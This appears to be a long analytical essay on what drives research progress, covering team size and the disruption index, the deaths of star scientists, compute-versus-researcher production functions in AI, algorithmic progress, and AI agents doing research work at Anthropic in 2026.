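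Teams have grown across science. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, report that single authors wrote about 32 per cent of papers in the 1970s and 13 per cent in the 2010s, while the share with ten or more authors rose from 0.3 to 6 per cent. They count only papers with at least five references and at least one citation. The number of single-author papers grew more than fivefold, but the number of team papers grew much faster. The usual explanations are that scientists have become more specialised and that communication has become cheaper. Neither explanation shows whether large teams do better research.

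### How the disruption index works

Citation counts show how much attention a paper received, but not whether it opened a new direction or improved an existing one. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the disruption index in 2017 to separate the two. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
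- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index is (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R) and runs from −1 to +1. A high score means that people who cite the paper usually don't cite the work it drew on, so it has displaced that work. A negative score means that people usually cite the two together, and researchers call such a paper developmental.

If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. If the paper had also cited a popular textbook that 100 otherwise unrelated papers cite, N_R would rise from 20 to 120 and the score would fall to 40 / 200, or 0.2, even though the discovery would be the same and just as many people would have used it. If ten of the 60 papers in the first group also cited the textbook, they would move to the second group and the score would fall again, to 0.1.

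A longer reference list can therefore make the same paper look less disruptive. Large teams tend to cite more papers than small teams, so this can skew comparisons between them.

### Sixty-five million papers, patents and programs

The best-known result about team size comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and found that small teams tended to disrupt science and technology, while large teams tended to develop them. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 draft by Wu, Wang and Evans, gave many of the details. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software.

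A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Teams of ten were 50 per cent more likely to produce a highly cited paper, but very rarely produced a highly disruptive one.

The effect may arise because small teams do different kinds of work. Running a particle accelerator takes a team, for example, while single authors write many of the review articles. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for each paper's subject. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. This is a good check, but it cannot rule out that scientists save their stranger ideas for papers they write alone, in which case the idea determines the size of the team.

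The evidence for software is limited. In the draft, the data covered almost 16 million projects, but only about 27,000 had the links to other projects that the index requires, and 69 per cent of the projects had the maximum score of 1.

Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and waited longer for recognition. On a measure of delayed attention, papers with one or two authors scored four times as high as those with ten. Large teams built on recent successes, which meant many people were ready to use their results at once. Large teams also often based later work on successful ideas from small ones. Similarly, eight people at Google designed the transformer, and far bigger groups built larger versions of it.

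The small teams' advantage did not appear among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged grants from several leading government agencies. In this group, papers by small teams were as developmental as those by large ones. Reviewers may have preferred safe proposals, applicants may have expected them to, or teams may have felt bound to carry out what they had promised. The agencies may also fund the type of science that is developmental anyway. James Evans, a co-author, told UChicago News in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should act like venture capitalists rather than big banks, backing many small and largely unconnected efforts and expecting most to fail. A similar argument supports funding twenty programmes the size of Hinton's instead of one the size of Cyc.

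### The dispute over reference lists

Other researchers soon questioned whether the index could support these conclusions. Alexander Petersen and colleagues found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after accounting for reference lists and citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced this result but traced it to counting only citations from a paper's first five years. When they used the same formula with a window of ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive. They argued that disruptive work by small teams takes a decade or longer to be noticed.

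In October 2026 Huang and Xie claimed to have reversed the result whatever the window. They first reproduced the small-team advantage in about 47 million publications, then showed that the average index falls steeply as a reference list grows, turns negative at about 11 references and levels off near zero after about 30. To see how much of this decline was mechanical, they shuffled the citations among papers while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper almost unchanged. Shuffling destroys any real information about which work displaced which, but about 85 per cent of the decline remained.

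They next randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. After this change, disruption rose with team size at every window from two to thirty years.

Deletion is a questionable way to make the comparison, however, because it removes real predecessors. In the example with 60, 20 and 20 papers, suppose the deleted reference is the only one that the 20 joint citers cited. They now count as citing the paper alone, and the paper's score rises from 0.4 to at least 0.8. Huang and Xie deleted references from the larger teams' papers but not from single-author papers, so the deletion itself may have caused some of the reversal. They acknowledge that it changes which predecessors remain, and they do not treat the exercise as a causal test.

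Their main alternative is a new measure called 1D. They calculate a disruption score against one reference at a time and average the results, so a longer reference list does not automatically lower the score. Average 1D rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They also tested how well each measure picked out papers that experts had already honoured, such as those behind Nobel Prizes. When they drew one honoured paper and one ordinary paper at random, 1D ranked the honoured one higher 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the prize. The older index did so 26 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

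Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is a 1995 paper on sodium that reported Bose–Einstein condensation, a state in which extremely cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. Another group had just achieved this in rubidium. The sodium experiment produced a condensate more than a hundred times as large and contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier discovery rather than replacing it. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which seems right, and +0.61 on the new one.

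The reason is partly arithmetic. If N papers cite the new work, *a* of them also cite a particular reference, and *b* others cite only that reference, the score against that reference is (N − 2a) / (N + b). The score is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the new work also cite the reference. If 1,000 papers cite the new work and only 100 cite an obscure reference, the score is (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.8, even when all 100 cite both. Most papers have a few famous references and many obscure ones. If one famous reference scores −0.6 and nine obscure ones score 0.8, the average is 0.66, although everyone who uses the paper may regard it as an extension of the famous one.

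Cases like the sodium paper are not rare. Of the 511 Nobel-winning papers that Lin and colleagues examined, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and the new measure gave positive scores to 106 of these. They also tried ignoring the plus or minus sign of the old index, so that strongly disruptive and strongly developmental papers both counted as unusual. This raised the old index's success at picking out Nobel papers from 78 to 89 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the new measure. More than half of the new measure's advantage therefore disappears when the old index is no longer used to distinguish the two kinds of paper.

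### Who has shown what

Huang and Xie make a good case against comparing the raw index across groups with different citation habits. Lin and colleagues make an equally good case that 1D is poor at identifying developmental work, so it is an odd way to judge who does more of it. 1D also seems to be higher for heavily cited papers. If only 150 papers had cited the work in the example above, instead of 1,000, its score against the same reference could have been as low as −0.33. Large teams receive more citations, which could account for part of their higher 1D.

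The two sides still disagree about how the old index relates to the length of the reference list. Lin and colleagues find no consistent relation, while Huang and Xie find a steep one. Both used the OpenAlex database, but Lin and colleagues analysed 9.4 million journal articles and Huang and Xie analysed a much broader set of publications, which may explain some of the difference.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers that originally had 20, 30 or 40 references, which avoids the problem with deletion. Larger teams, especially those of ten or more, more often wrote papers that ranked among the most developmental 5 per cent. This supports the original claim about large teams, but it does not show that small teams more often write the most disruptive papers, because large teams could be more common at both extremes. The 2025 regressions support the claim about small teams, but they rely on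 the usual statistical adjustments.

So it looks fairly safe to say that large teams often develop existing work, but the claim that small teams are better at disruption is now in doubt. Even if one side is entirely right, team size is a weak guide to any particular paper. The gap of 0.06 in average 1D between single authors and the largest teams is about 0.4 of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread) between papers. Huang and Xie also point out that they have not estimated the effect of adding an author. Larger teams may have more equipment, different topics or better-known leaders, and the index cannot separate these.

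### Measures of AI papers alone

There is little work of this kind on AI alone. The nearest example, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), compares AI papers by universities, companies and mixed groups on citations, disruptiveness and novelty. Mixed groups were more likely to write highly cited papers, and purely academic groups were more likely to contribute novel ideas. Larger teams received more citations within three years, but the study is mainly about who employs the authors. Three years is also too short to judge disruption if small teams' ideas take ten years to be noticed.

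The large studies provide less evidence about AI than their size suggests. Computing was one of the few consistent exceptions to the pattern that Wu and colleagues found. They attributed this to their data, which included only journal articles, whereas computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. AlexNet and the transformer were both conference papers. Huang and Xie tested 1D on 276 computer science papers that had won awards for lasting influence, including some from three computer vision conferences. The measure identified these papers well, but this result does not show whether small or large teams wrote the more disruptive AI papers.

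A bigger problem is that the index measures disruption, which is different from progress. GPT-3 used much the same design as its predecessors, and researchers who write about it have good reason to cite the transformer too, so the index would probably class it as developmental. But GPT-3 could do many things that earlier programs could not, so a field can progress rapidly by scaling up one good idea. The index is more useful for studying where new directions come from, though researchers must still wait years for an answer.

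### When a leading scientist dies

Economists have studied scientists' deaths to isolate one person's effect, because a death removes the scientist but leaves most of the students, equipment and money in place. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover.

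That result could mean that the star supplied ideas, or grants and introductions. It also leaves out everyone who had never worked with the star. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin included these outsiders in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, roughly the top 5 per cent of the profession in American academia, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

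For each of these scientists, the researchers took the papers from the last five years of the scientist's life that listed him or her as the last author, which in biology normally means the head of the laboratory. A program then used subject headings and wording to find other papers on the same narrow topic, which gave 3,076 small subfields. The researchers matched these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who had not died, and compared how the two groups changed.

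The results are gains and losses relative to similar subfields. This comparison matters because the subfields were generally shrinking by then. If a subfield whose star scientist died went from 100 papers a year to 90, while similar subfields went from 100 to 80, the death would count as a gain of 12.5 per cent.

After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. Both effects grew over time. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers beforehand, so their decline reduced the subfield's total by a little over 2 per cent, while the non-collaborators' increase raised it by between 7 and 8 per cent. On average, subfields therefore did not publish less after losing a star. The net gain of about 5 per cent is close to the team's direct estimate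 of 5.2 per cent, which is too imprecise to distinguish confidently from zero.

Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on its central questions, but drew on more recent research and mostly did not cite the star. Their extra papers were also disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues applied the disruption index to these papers and found no sign that they had overturned earlier work, though the index may not be a reliable measure.

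Few of the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. The effect was larger for the most accomplished stars, which suggests that outsiders did not want to challenge them. Outsiders also seemed to hold back when the star's collaborators were close-knit or had influence over funding, though most of those differences were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

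These results suggest that persistence does not always help a field. Hinton's was valuable because he was defending a minority view, but a leader who persists with the majority view may keep better ideas out, even unintentionally. The subfields that gained most after a star's death were those where the star's work had already been losing momentum. Such a person had probably still done much more good than harm over a whole career, and the study measures only the end of it.

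The deaths changed the direction of research more clearly than its pace. The newcomers did not publish more in total or win more grants, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere, and biology as a whole did not speed up.

### German universities after dismissals and bombing

Fabian Waldinger compared the effects of losing scientists with the effects of losing physical capital. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933, and Allied bombing destroyed university buildings during the Second World War. Neither the government nor the bombers chose their targets by how productive a department was likely to be. Some departments lost many scientists and few buildings, and others the reverse, so Waldinger could estimate the two effects separately.

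Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. Only the loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run, and losing star scientists was especially damaging. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Waldinger concluded that a country or university that wants more research may do well to spend money on attracting excellent scientists.

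The comparison is in percentages, and ten per cent of a department's scientists may cost much more or much less than ten per cent of its buildings, so the result does not show how a university should spend additional money. The effect of bombing was temporary, but this depended on reconstruction. The harm would presumably have continued in a department that never got its laboratory back.

In Waldinger's study, German departments did not recover from the loss of their scientists, while in the studies of American biologists, the subfields did. These results are compatible, since a subfield can recruit anyone who becomes interested in it, but a department has to find somebody good who is willing to move there. Many of the dismissed Germans also carried on their work abroad, which benefited the places that received them, so the loss to world physics was smaller than the loss to Germany.

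### What carries over to a field that runs on chips

Waldinger's finding about people probably carries over to AI better than his finding about buildings. Edinburgh took about a decade to rebuild its AI group after the cuts of the 1970s. The finding about buildings is harder to apply because a chemist whose laboratory burned down in 1945 could still think, teach and perhaps borrow a bench, while an AI group that loses its chips cannot test anything at scale until it gets more. A group with money and a supplier could replace them within months. DeepSeek has found it hard to buy enough chips even with money, so a company in its position might need much longer.

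A university can use a building for fifty years, but a laboratory that stopped buying computers would fall behind within two or three. We can therefore learn little from a one-time loss of buildings to bombing about the effects of a steady shortage of compute, which is the more common complaint in AI.

The finding about outsiders has a similar limit. Biologists who wanted to enter a dead star's subfield needed a laboratory and a grant, which many already had. Someone with a new idea for training the largest language models may need thousands of chips, and the companies that own them decide who can use them. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields with expensive, specialised equipment. Their data allow only a rough test of this, using the tenth of subfields that relied heavily on clinical trials. The effects there were about the same size, but the sample was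 too small to support a firm conclusion, and a hospital trial is not very similar to a data centre. Their results probably fit the cheaper parts of AI best, where a newcomer can still get results with eight graphics processors.

Progress in AI may also depend less on the deaths of leading scientists than progress in biology does. Marvin Minsky, whose book had helped put neural networks out of favour, was still alive when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. AlexNet's creators had a lower error rate on a public test, so they did not have to wait for him to die or change his mind. A newcomer to a branch of cell biology usually has no such score and has to persuade the people already working in it.

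No comparable study of AI researchers seems to exist, and one would be hard to carry out. The field is young and few of its leaders have died in mid-career. Many more have changed employers, but they chose when to leave and where to go. If a laboratory does worse after its best researcher resigns, the resignation may have caused the decline, or the researcher may have left because they expected it.

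## Estimates of what researchers and computing each contribute

Counting researchers and computers is easier than measuring what a laboratory loses when its best researcher leaves, so most statistical work on AI treats researchers as interchangeable. It estimates how much more a field or company produces when it has more researchers or more compute. These estimates tell us little about talent or persistence, but they are directly relevant to the choice between paying for computers and paying for staff.

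### Five doublings of compute for one of output

The estimate that covers the longest period comes from Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They compare about fifty years of AI research with the Cobb–Douglas production function, a formula that economists have used since 1928:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Douglas and Verstyuk model output as a function of computing power, the number of researchers and productivity. They set the elasticity of output with respect to computing power at 0.20, so one per cent more compute raises output by about 0.2 per cent, while one per cent more researchers raises it by about 0.8 per cent.

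An input with a small elasticity can still drive most of the growth in output if the input grows fast enough. Computing power has doubled roughly every two years. With an elasticity of 0.2, each doubling multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so computing power alone should double output every ten years (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). The numbers of AI papers and patents grew at about that rate. The number of researchers would have to double every eight years to contribute as much as computing power. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, it would account for only about a quarter of the growth in output, and output would double a little sooner than every ten years.

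The formula fits papers and patents well, but that is a fairly weak test, because any two quantities that rise steadily for decades look similar on a graph. The formula fits measures of AI capabilities less well. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from results on thousands of benchmarks, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. With α at 0.20, compute would have to double about every seven months to produce that growth.

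Douglas and Verstyuk had no figures for the computing used in AI, so they used the stock of all privately owned computers in the United States and assumed that AI's share of it never changed. They doubt this assumption. The revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, was equivalent to 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. They also quote an estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months over that period.

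The same assumption weakens a remark in one of their footnotes. They note that the "AI winters", the periods of reduced funding from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, do not look like outliers. This is weak evidence that funding cuts hardly mattered, because most of their data before 2000 are ten years apart, so a six-year slump could fall between two points. Their inputs also cover the whole computer industry, which kept growing while AI laboratories lost grants. Moravec complained that AI projects did not share in the growth of computing before 1990, and the formula cannot test his claim because it is based on the opposite assumption.

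### The payroll of which industry?

Douglas and Verstyuk took α from payrolls rather than fitting the formula to the history of AI. If one per cent more staff raises output by 0.8 per cent, and pay is only half of revenue, then hiring one per cent more people costs 0.5 per cent of revenue and brings in 0.8 per cent. Sensible managers would keep hiring until pay reached 80 per cent of revenue. An economist can therefore work backwards from pay's share of revenue to the elasticity. In the American industry called scientific research and development services, pay was about 80 per cent of the value the industry added in 2017, which leaves 20 per cent for everything else.

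That industry covers far more than AI, and AI laboratories divide their money very differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a research review, cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training leading models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, α would be about 0.67 and the ranking would reverse: one per cent more compute would add twice as much as one per cent more researchers. Output would then double every three years even if compute doubled only every two. The benchmark index grew at a similar rate, but this may be a coincidence, since nobody knows whether AI laboratories divided their spending this way in the 1980s.

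The payroll method also assumes that managers have already found the best mix of staff and computers, so that the last dollar spent on either brings the same progress. The method is therefore poorly suited to detecting a shortage of either. DeepSeek's founder, for example, said the company was short of chips. A company in that position spends less on chips than it would like, so its payroll share exaggerates what extra staff would add.

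Another problem with the Cobb–Douglas formula is that it has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which means that a company should spend the same shares of its money on staff and compute however their prices change. But at the leading AI laboratories, the share spent on staff has fallen.

### How far ten times the researchers would go

Whitfill and Wu use a more flexible formula, in which σ can take any value from zero upwards. Research effort, F, depends on research compute, K, and labour, L:

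F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, and as σ approaches zero, effort depends only on the scarcer input.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, and a laboratory then hires ten times as many researchers without buying more computers. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the bracket contains half of 1 plus half of 1/10, or 0.55. Effort rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times its old level. The table gives the results for other values of σ and for a hundred times as many researchers.

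| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could not quite double the laboratory's effort, because they would all be waiting for a share of the same computers. At σ = 1 or above, adding researchers could raise effort without limit. If the laboratory had ten times as many researchers and ten times as much compute, effort would rise tenfold at every value of σ.

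Whitfill and Wu also raise F to a power λ, which is at most one, to allow for the parallelisation penalty. If λ were 0.5, the 4.6-fold rise in effort would increase the pace of improvement only about 2.1-fold. A separate term allows for ideas getting harder or easier to find as algorithms improve. Whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips depends on λ, this separate term and σ.

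### Two answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies bought as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use ten times as much compute per employee, σ is one. If σ were 2.58, the company would use about 380 times as much, and if it were zero, the amount would not change.

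The data come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and 11 of the 27 firm-years are DeepMind's. Many of the numbers are rough. Wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's first years come from financial statements, but Whitfill and Wu pieced together most of the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They had to guess which chips each company used in each year. When a company released no major model in a given year, they assumed its training compute was the same as the year before.

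Their main formula gives a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers good substitutes for compute. But they worried that it doesn't account for the growing size of models. An experiment that was informative when the best model was GPT-2 may be far too small to show whether an idea will work on GPT-4. So they tried another version, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could run. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the company's models. This version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

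The same purchases can support both answers. For example, suppose that over several years the price of a calculation falls by three quarters, wages double, and a company hires five times as many people. Its models and its experiments each need 100 times as much compute.

- The company now has 20 times as much compute per employee, and compute is an eighth as expensive relative to wages. It has bought a great deal more of what became cheap, and σ comes out at 1.4.
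- A frontier-sized experiment needs 100 times as many calculations at a quarter of the price, so it costs 25 times as much. The company runs the same number as before and has a fifth as many per employee. It has bought nearly as many as it could while their price rose far faster than wages, and σ comes out at 0.6.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.58 and −0.10, and the choice of formula matters much more. Even with the larger of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report, the first estimate stays above one and the second below it. The version with experiments also explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but this is little evidence that the formula is right, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

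Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, which is a little generous. The main estimate falls to 1.49 when only the years since 2020 are included, with a margin of error that easily includes one. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. The low estimates are more stable, and all of them are close to zero or negative. Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

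The contributions of researchers and computing are hard to separate partly because both inputs grew together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory triples both inputs, a Cobb–Douglas formula predicts the same increase in effort whether it gives researchers 80 per cent of the weight or 20 per cent.

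### How much computing goes into experiments

Laboratories rarely publish what they spend on experiments, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year, and call the result their coarsest variable.

Epoch AI has examined OpenAI's 2024 spending in more detail. Press reports of documents shown to investors put training compute at $3 billion, running models for customers at $1.8 billion, and research compute at $1 billion. The research figure was spread over several years for accounting purposes, and Epoch AI assumed that the actual cost that year was $2 billion. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development. It then estimated the cost of training the models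 OpenAI released, using the likely number of chips and training time for GPT-4.5 and estimates of the computation for the others.

Those final training runs cost only about $500 million. The rest of the $5 billion went on experiments, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. Denain and Wu (2026) made similar estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

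| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs | Other research spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because about 40 per cent of its final training cost comes from one video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Researchers also use chips less efficiently in experiments than in a final run, since jobs fail and machines stand idle between them. But even if a dollar spent on experiments bought only half as much computing as one spent on a final run, OpenAI's ratio would be nearly 5:1 in favour of research. Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of 1:3 in favour of training,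 and applied it to figures for the final training of released models.

An error of this size might not affect the estimates of σ. If the true ratio had been 9:1 at every company in every year, research compute would be 27 times their figure throughout, but it would have grown at the same rate, so both estimates would be unchanged. A ratio that changed over time would distort them much more. If the company in the example had spent twice as much on research compute relative to training at the start as at the end, its research compute would have grown 50-fold instead of 100-fold. The two values of σ would then be 1.1 and 0.9, and most of the disagreement would disappear.

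The ratio probably does change. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5, released in 2025, as an exception. OpenAI's total spending on compute kept rising. It spent about $7 billion in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These changes came after the period Whitfill and Wu studied, but there is no particular reason to think the ratio was constant before then.

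The spending figures are more useful than either value of σ for understanding what holds research back. A company that uses nine tenths of its research and development compute for something other than its final models evidently values experiments highly. Buying more compute for research is therefore quite different from training a larger model, although both appear in the accounts as spending on chips.

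### Better algorithms that need bigger computers

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by the compute it saves. A new method that matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold gain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that such gains multiplied to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Crediting all of this to researchers, and only the growth in hardware to compute, may understate what compute contributes.

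*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce the gain by replacing the improvements in a small modern transformer with older methods, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Several improvements also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older design, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. The total was still less than a hundredfold after adding published estimates for better data and other changes the paper had not tested.

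Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by comparing models of different sizes. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language models before the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger models of 2023 and estimated that switching to the transformer had by then reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

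The other change whose value depended on scale was a correction to how developers divided extra compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 paper had led them to put most of it into larger models, but 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla showed that they should increase model size and training data equally. At the scale of 2023, this correction was worth a factor of about 3.7. All the remaining improvements in the estimate were together worth a factor of 2.6.

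Together these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The original estimate is 6.5 times as large, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain, if every doubling counts equally.

This result makes it hard to divide the credit between researchers and computing. By these estimates, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017, when it was published. By 2023 the factor was several times larger, mainly because companies were training much larger models. Someone using only the small amount of compute in Gundlach's experiments would have gained about 20-fold from all the algorithmic progress since 2012, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from ten years of Moore's law.

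Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence, in which a model's ability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With algorithm quality of 100 and compute of 10, ability is 10 × 10, or 100. Doubling the compute would quadruple ability, but doubling the quality of the algorithms would not change it. Real AI development is surely less extreme, but a laboratory could have more good ideas than it has the compute to use.

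Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that past progress brought larger gains at large scales. That claim seems well supported, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so a small error in the trend could become a large one when extended to the scale of 2023. The LSTM might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning large versions of it as they spent on transformers. Ho and colleagues had also looked for a dependence on scale in data on published models and found it negligible. The effect would have been hard to detect in their data, however, because the newer models mostly used more compute as well as better algorithms.

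Scale also affects how researchers find ideas. If a method helps only large models, a group with small computers may reject it, which supports Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments. But the transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM in models small enough for a university to train. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but they do not identify one.

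### What researchers said they lacked

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked researchers what was holding them back, which none of the studies above did. They ran the survey, published as *Resource Democratization*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They collected contact details for about 27,000 people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and about 3,900 people with AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete answers and 123 partial ones, so if they wrote to everybody, fewer than one in fifty replied. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities.

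Respondents first thought of the project in which they had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute and 51 per cent of unique data. The wording probably explains some of this difference, because hardly any researcher would say that a successful project needed no particular skill, whereas many good projects do not need large amounts of compute. The question also does not measure whether an input was scarce.

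Answers to a question about budgets are a better guide to what limits research most. If their project's budget doubled, 52 per cent of respondents said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough compute.

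The same people gave compute much more credit when they considered the field as a whole. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, the highest figure for any of the five causes listed, while 32 per cent said the same of growth in the number of researchers. These answers are compatible because a typical project can be short of people while a few very large projects, or the falling price of computing, account for most of the field's progress. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula similarly combines fast growth in compute with a higher elasticity for researchers.

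Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the main exception. They worried more about getting enough of it in future, changed their plans more often because of shortages, and more often chose compute as their first budget priority, according to CSET. The direction of cause and effect is unclear, because people who like large experiments may choose subjects that need them. Still, these respondents' work was the closest in the survey to that of today's leading laboratories, though most of it was on a much smaller scale. The highest category on the survey's chart began at about 50,000 GPU hours, and DeepSeek later used more than fifty times that amount for the final training of V3.

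The survey is also old for such a fast-changing field. Nearly all the responses date from the spring and summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the recent growth in spending. Only 40 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that compute would drive progress in the following decade, compared with 53 per cent for better algorithms. OpenAI's $50 billion commitment suggests that its managers rate compute more highly. The survey is still reasonable evidence that most American AI researchers in 2022 wanted colleagues more than compute, but it does not show what limits a company that trains the largest models in 2026.

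Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at those companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers could show whether the inputs are complements, but managers would need very good judgement, because doubling one input has fairly similar effects whether σ is low or high. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish the cases better, though managers have less experience of such a change. The best test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive with human researchers and suggest using AI labour instead.

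## AI agents as additional researchers in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies added a great deal of AI labour in the form of agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, read the results and continue for hours with little help. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. This was not a controlled experiment, but if a shortage of labour had been holding AI research back, an addition of this size should have made it noticeably faster.

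### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the new code added to Anthropic's software, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. Some of the extra output also went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would presumably never have spent that long on the problem, so the fixes did not save four years of labour.

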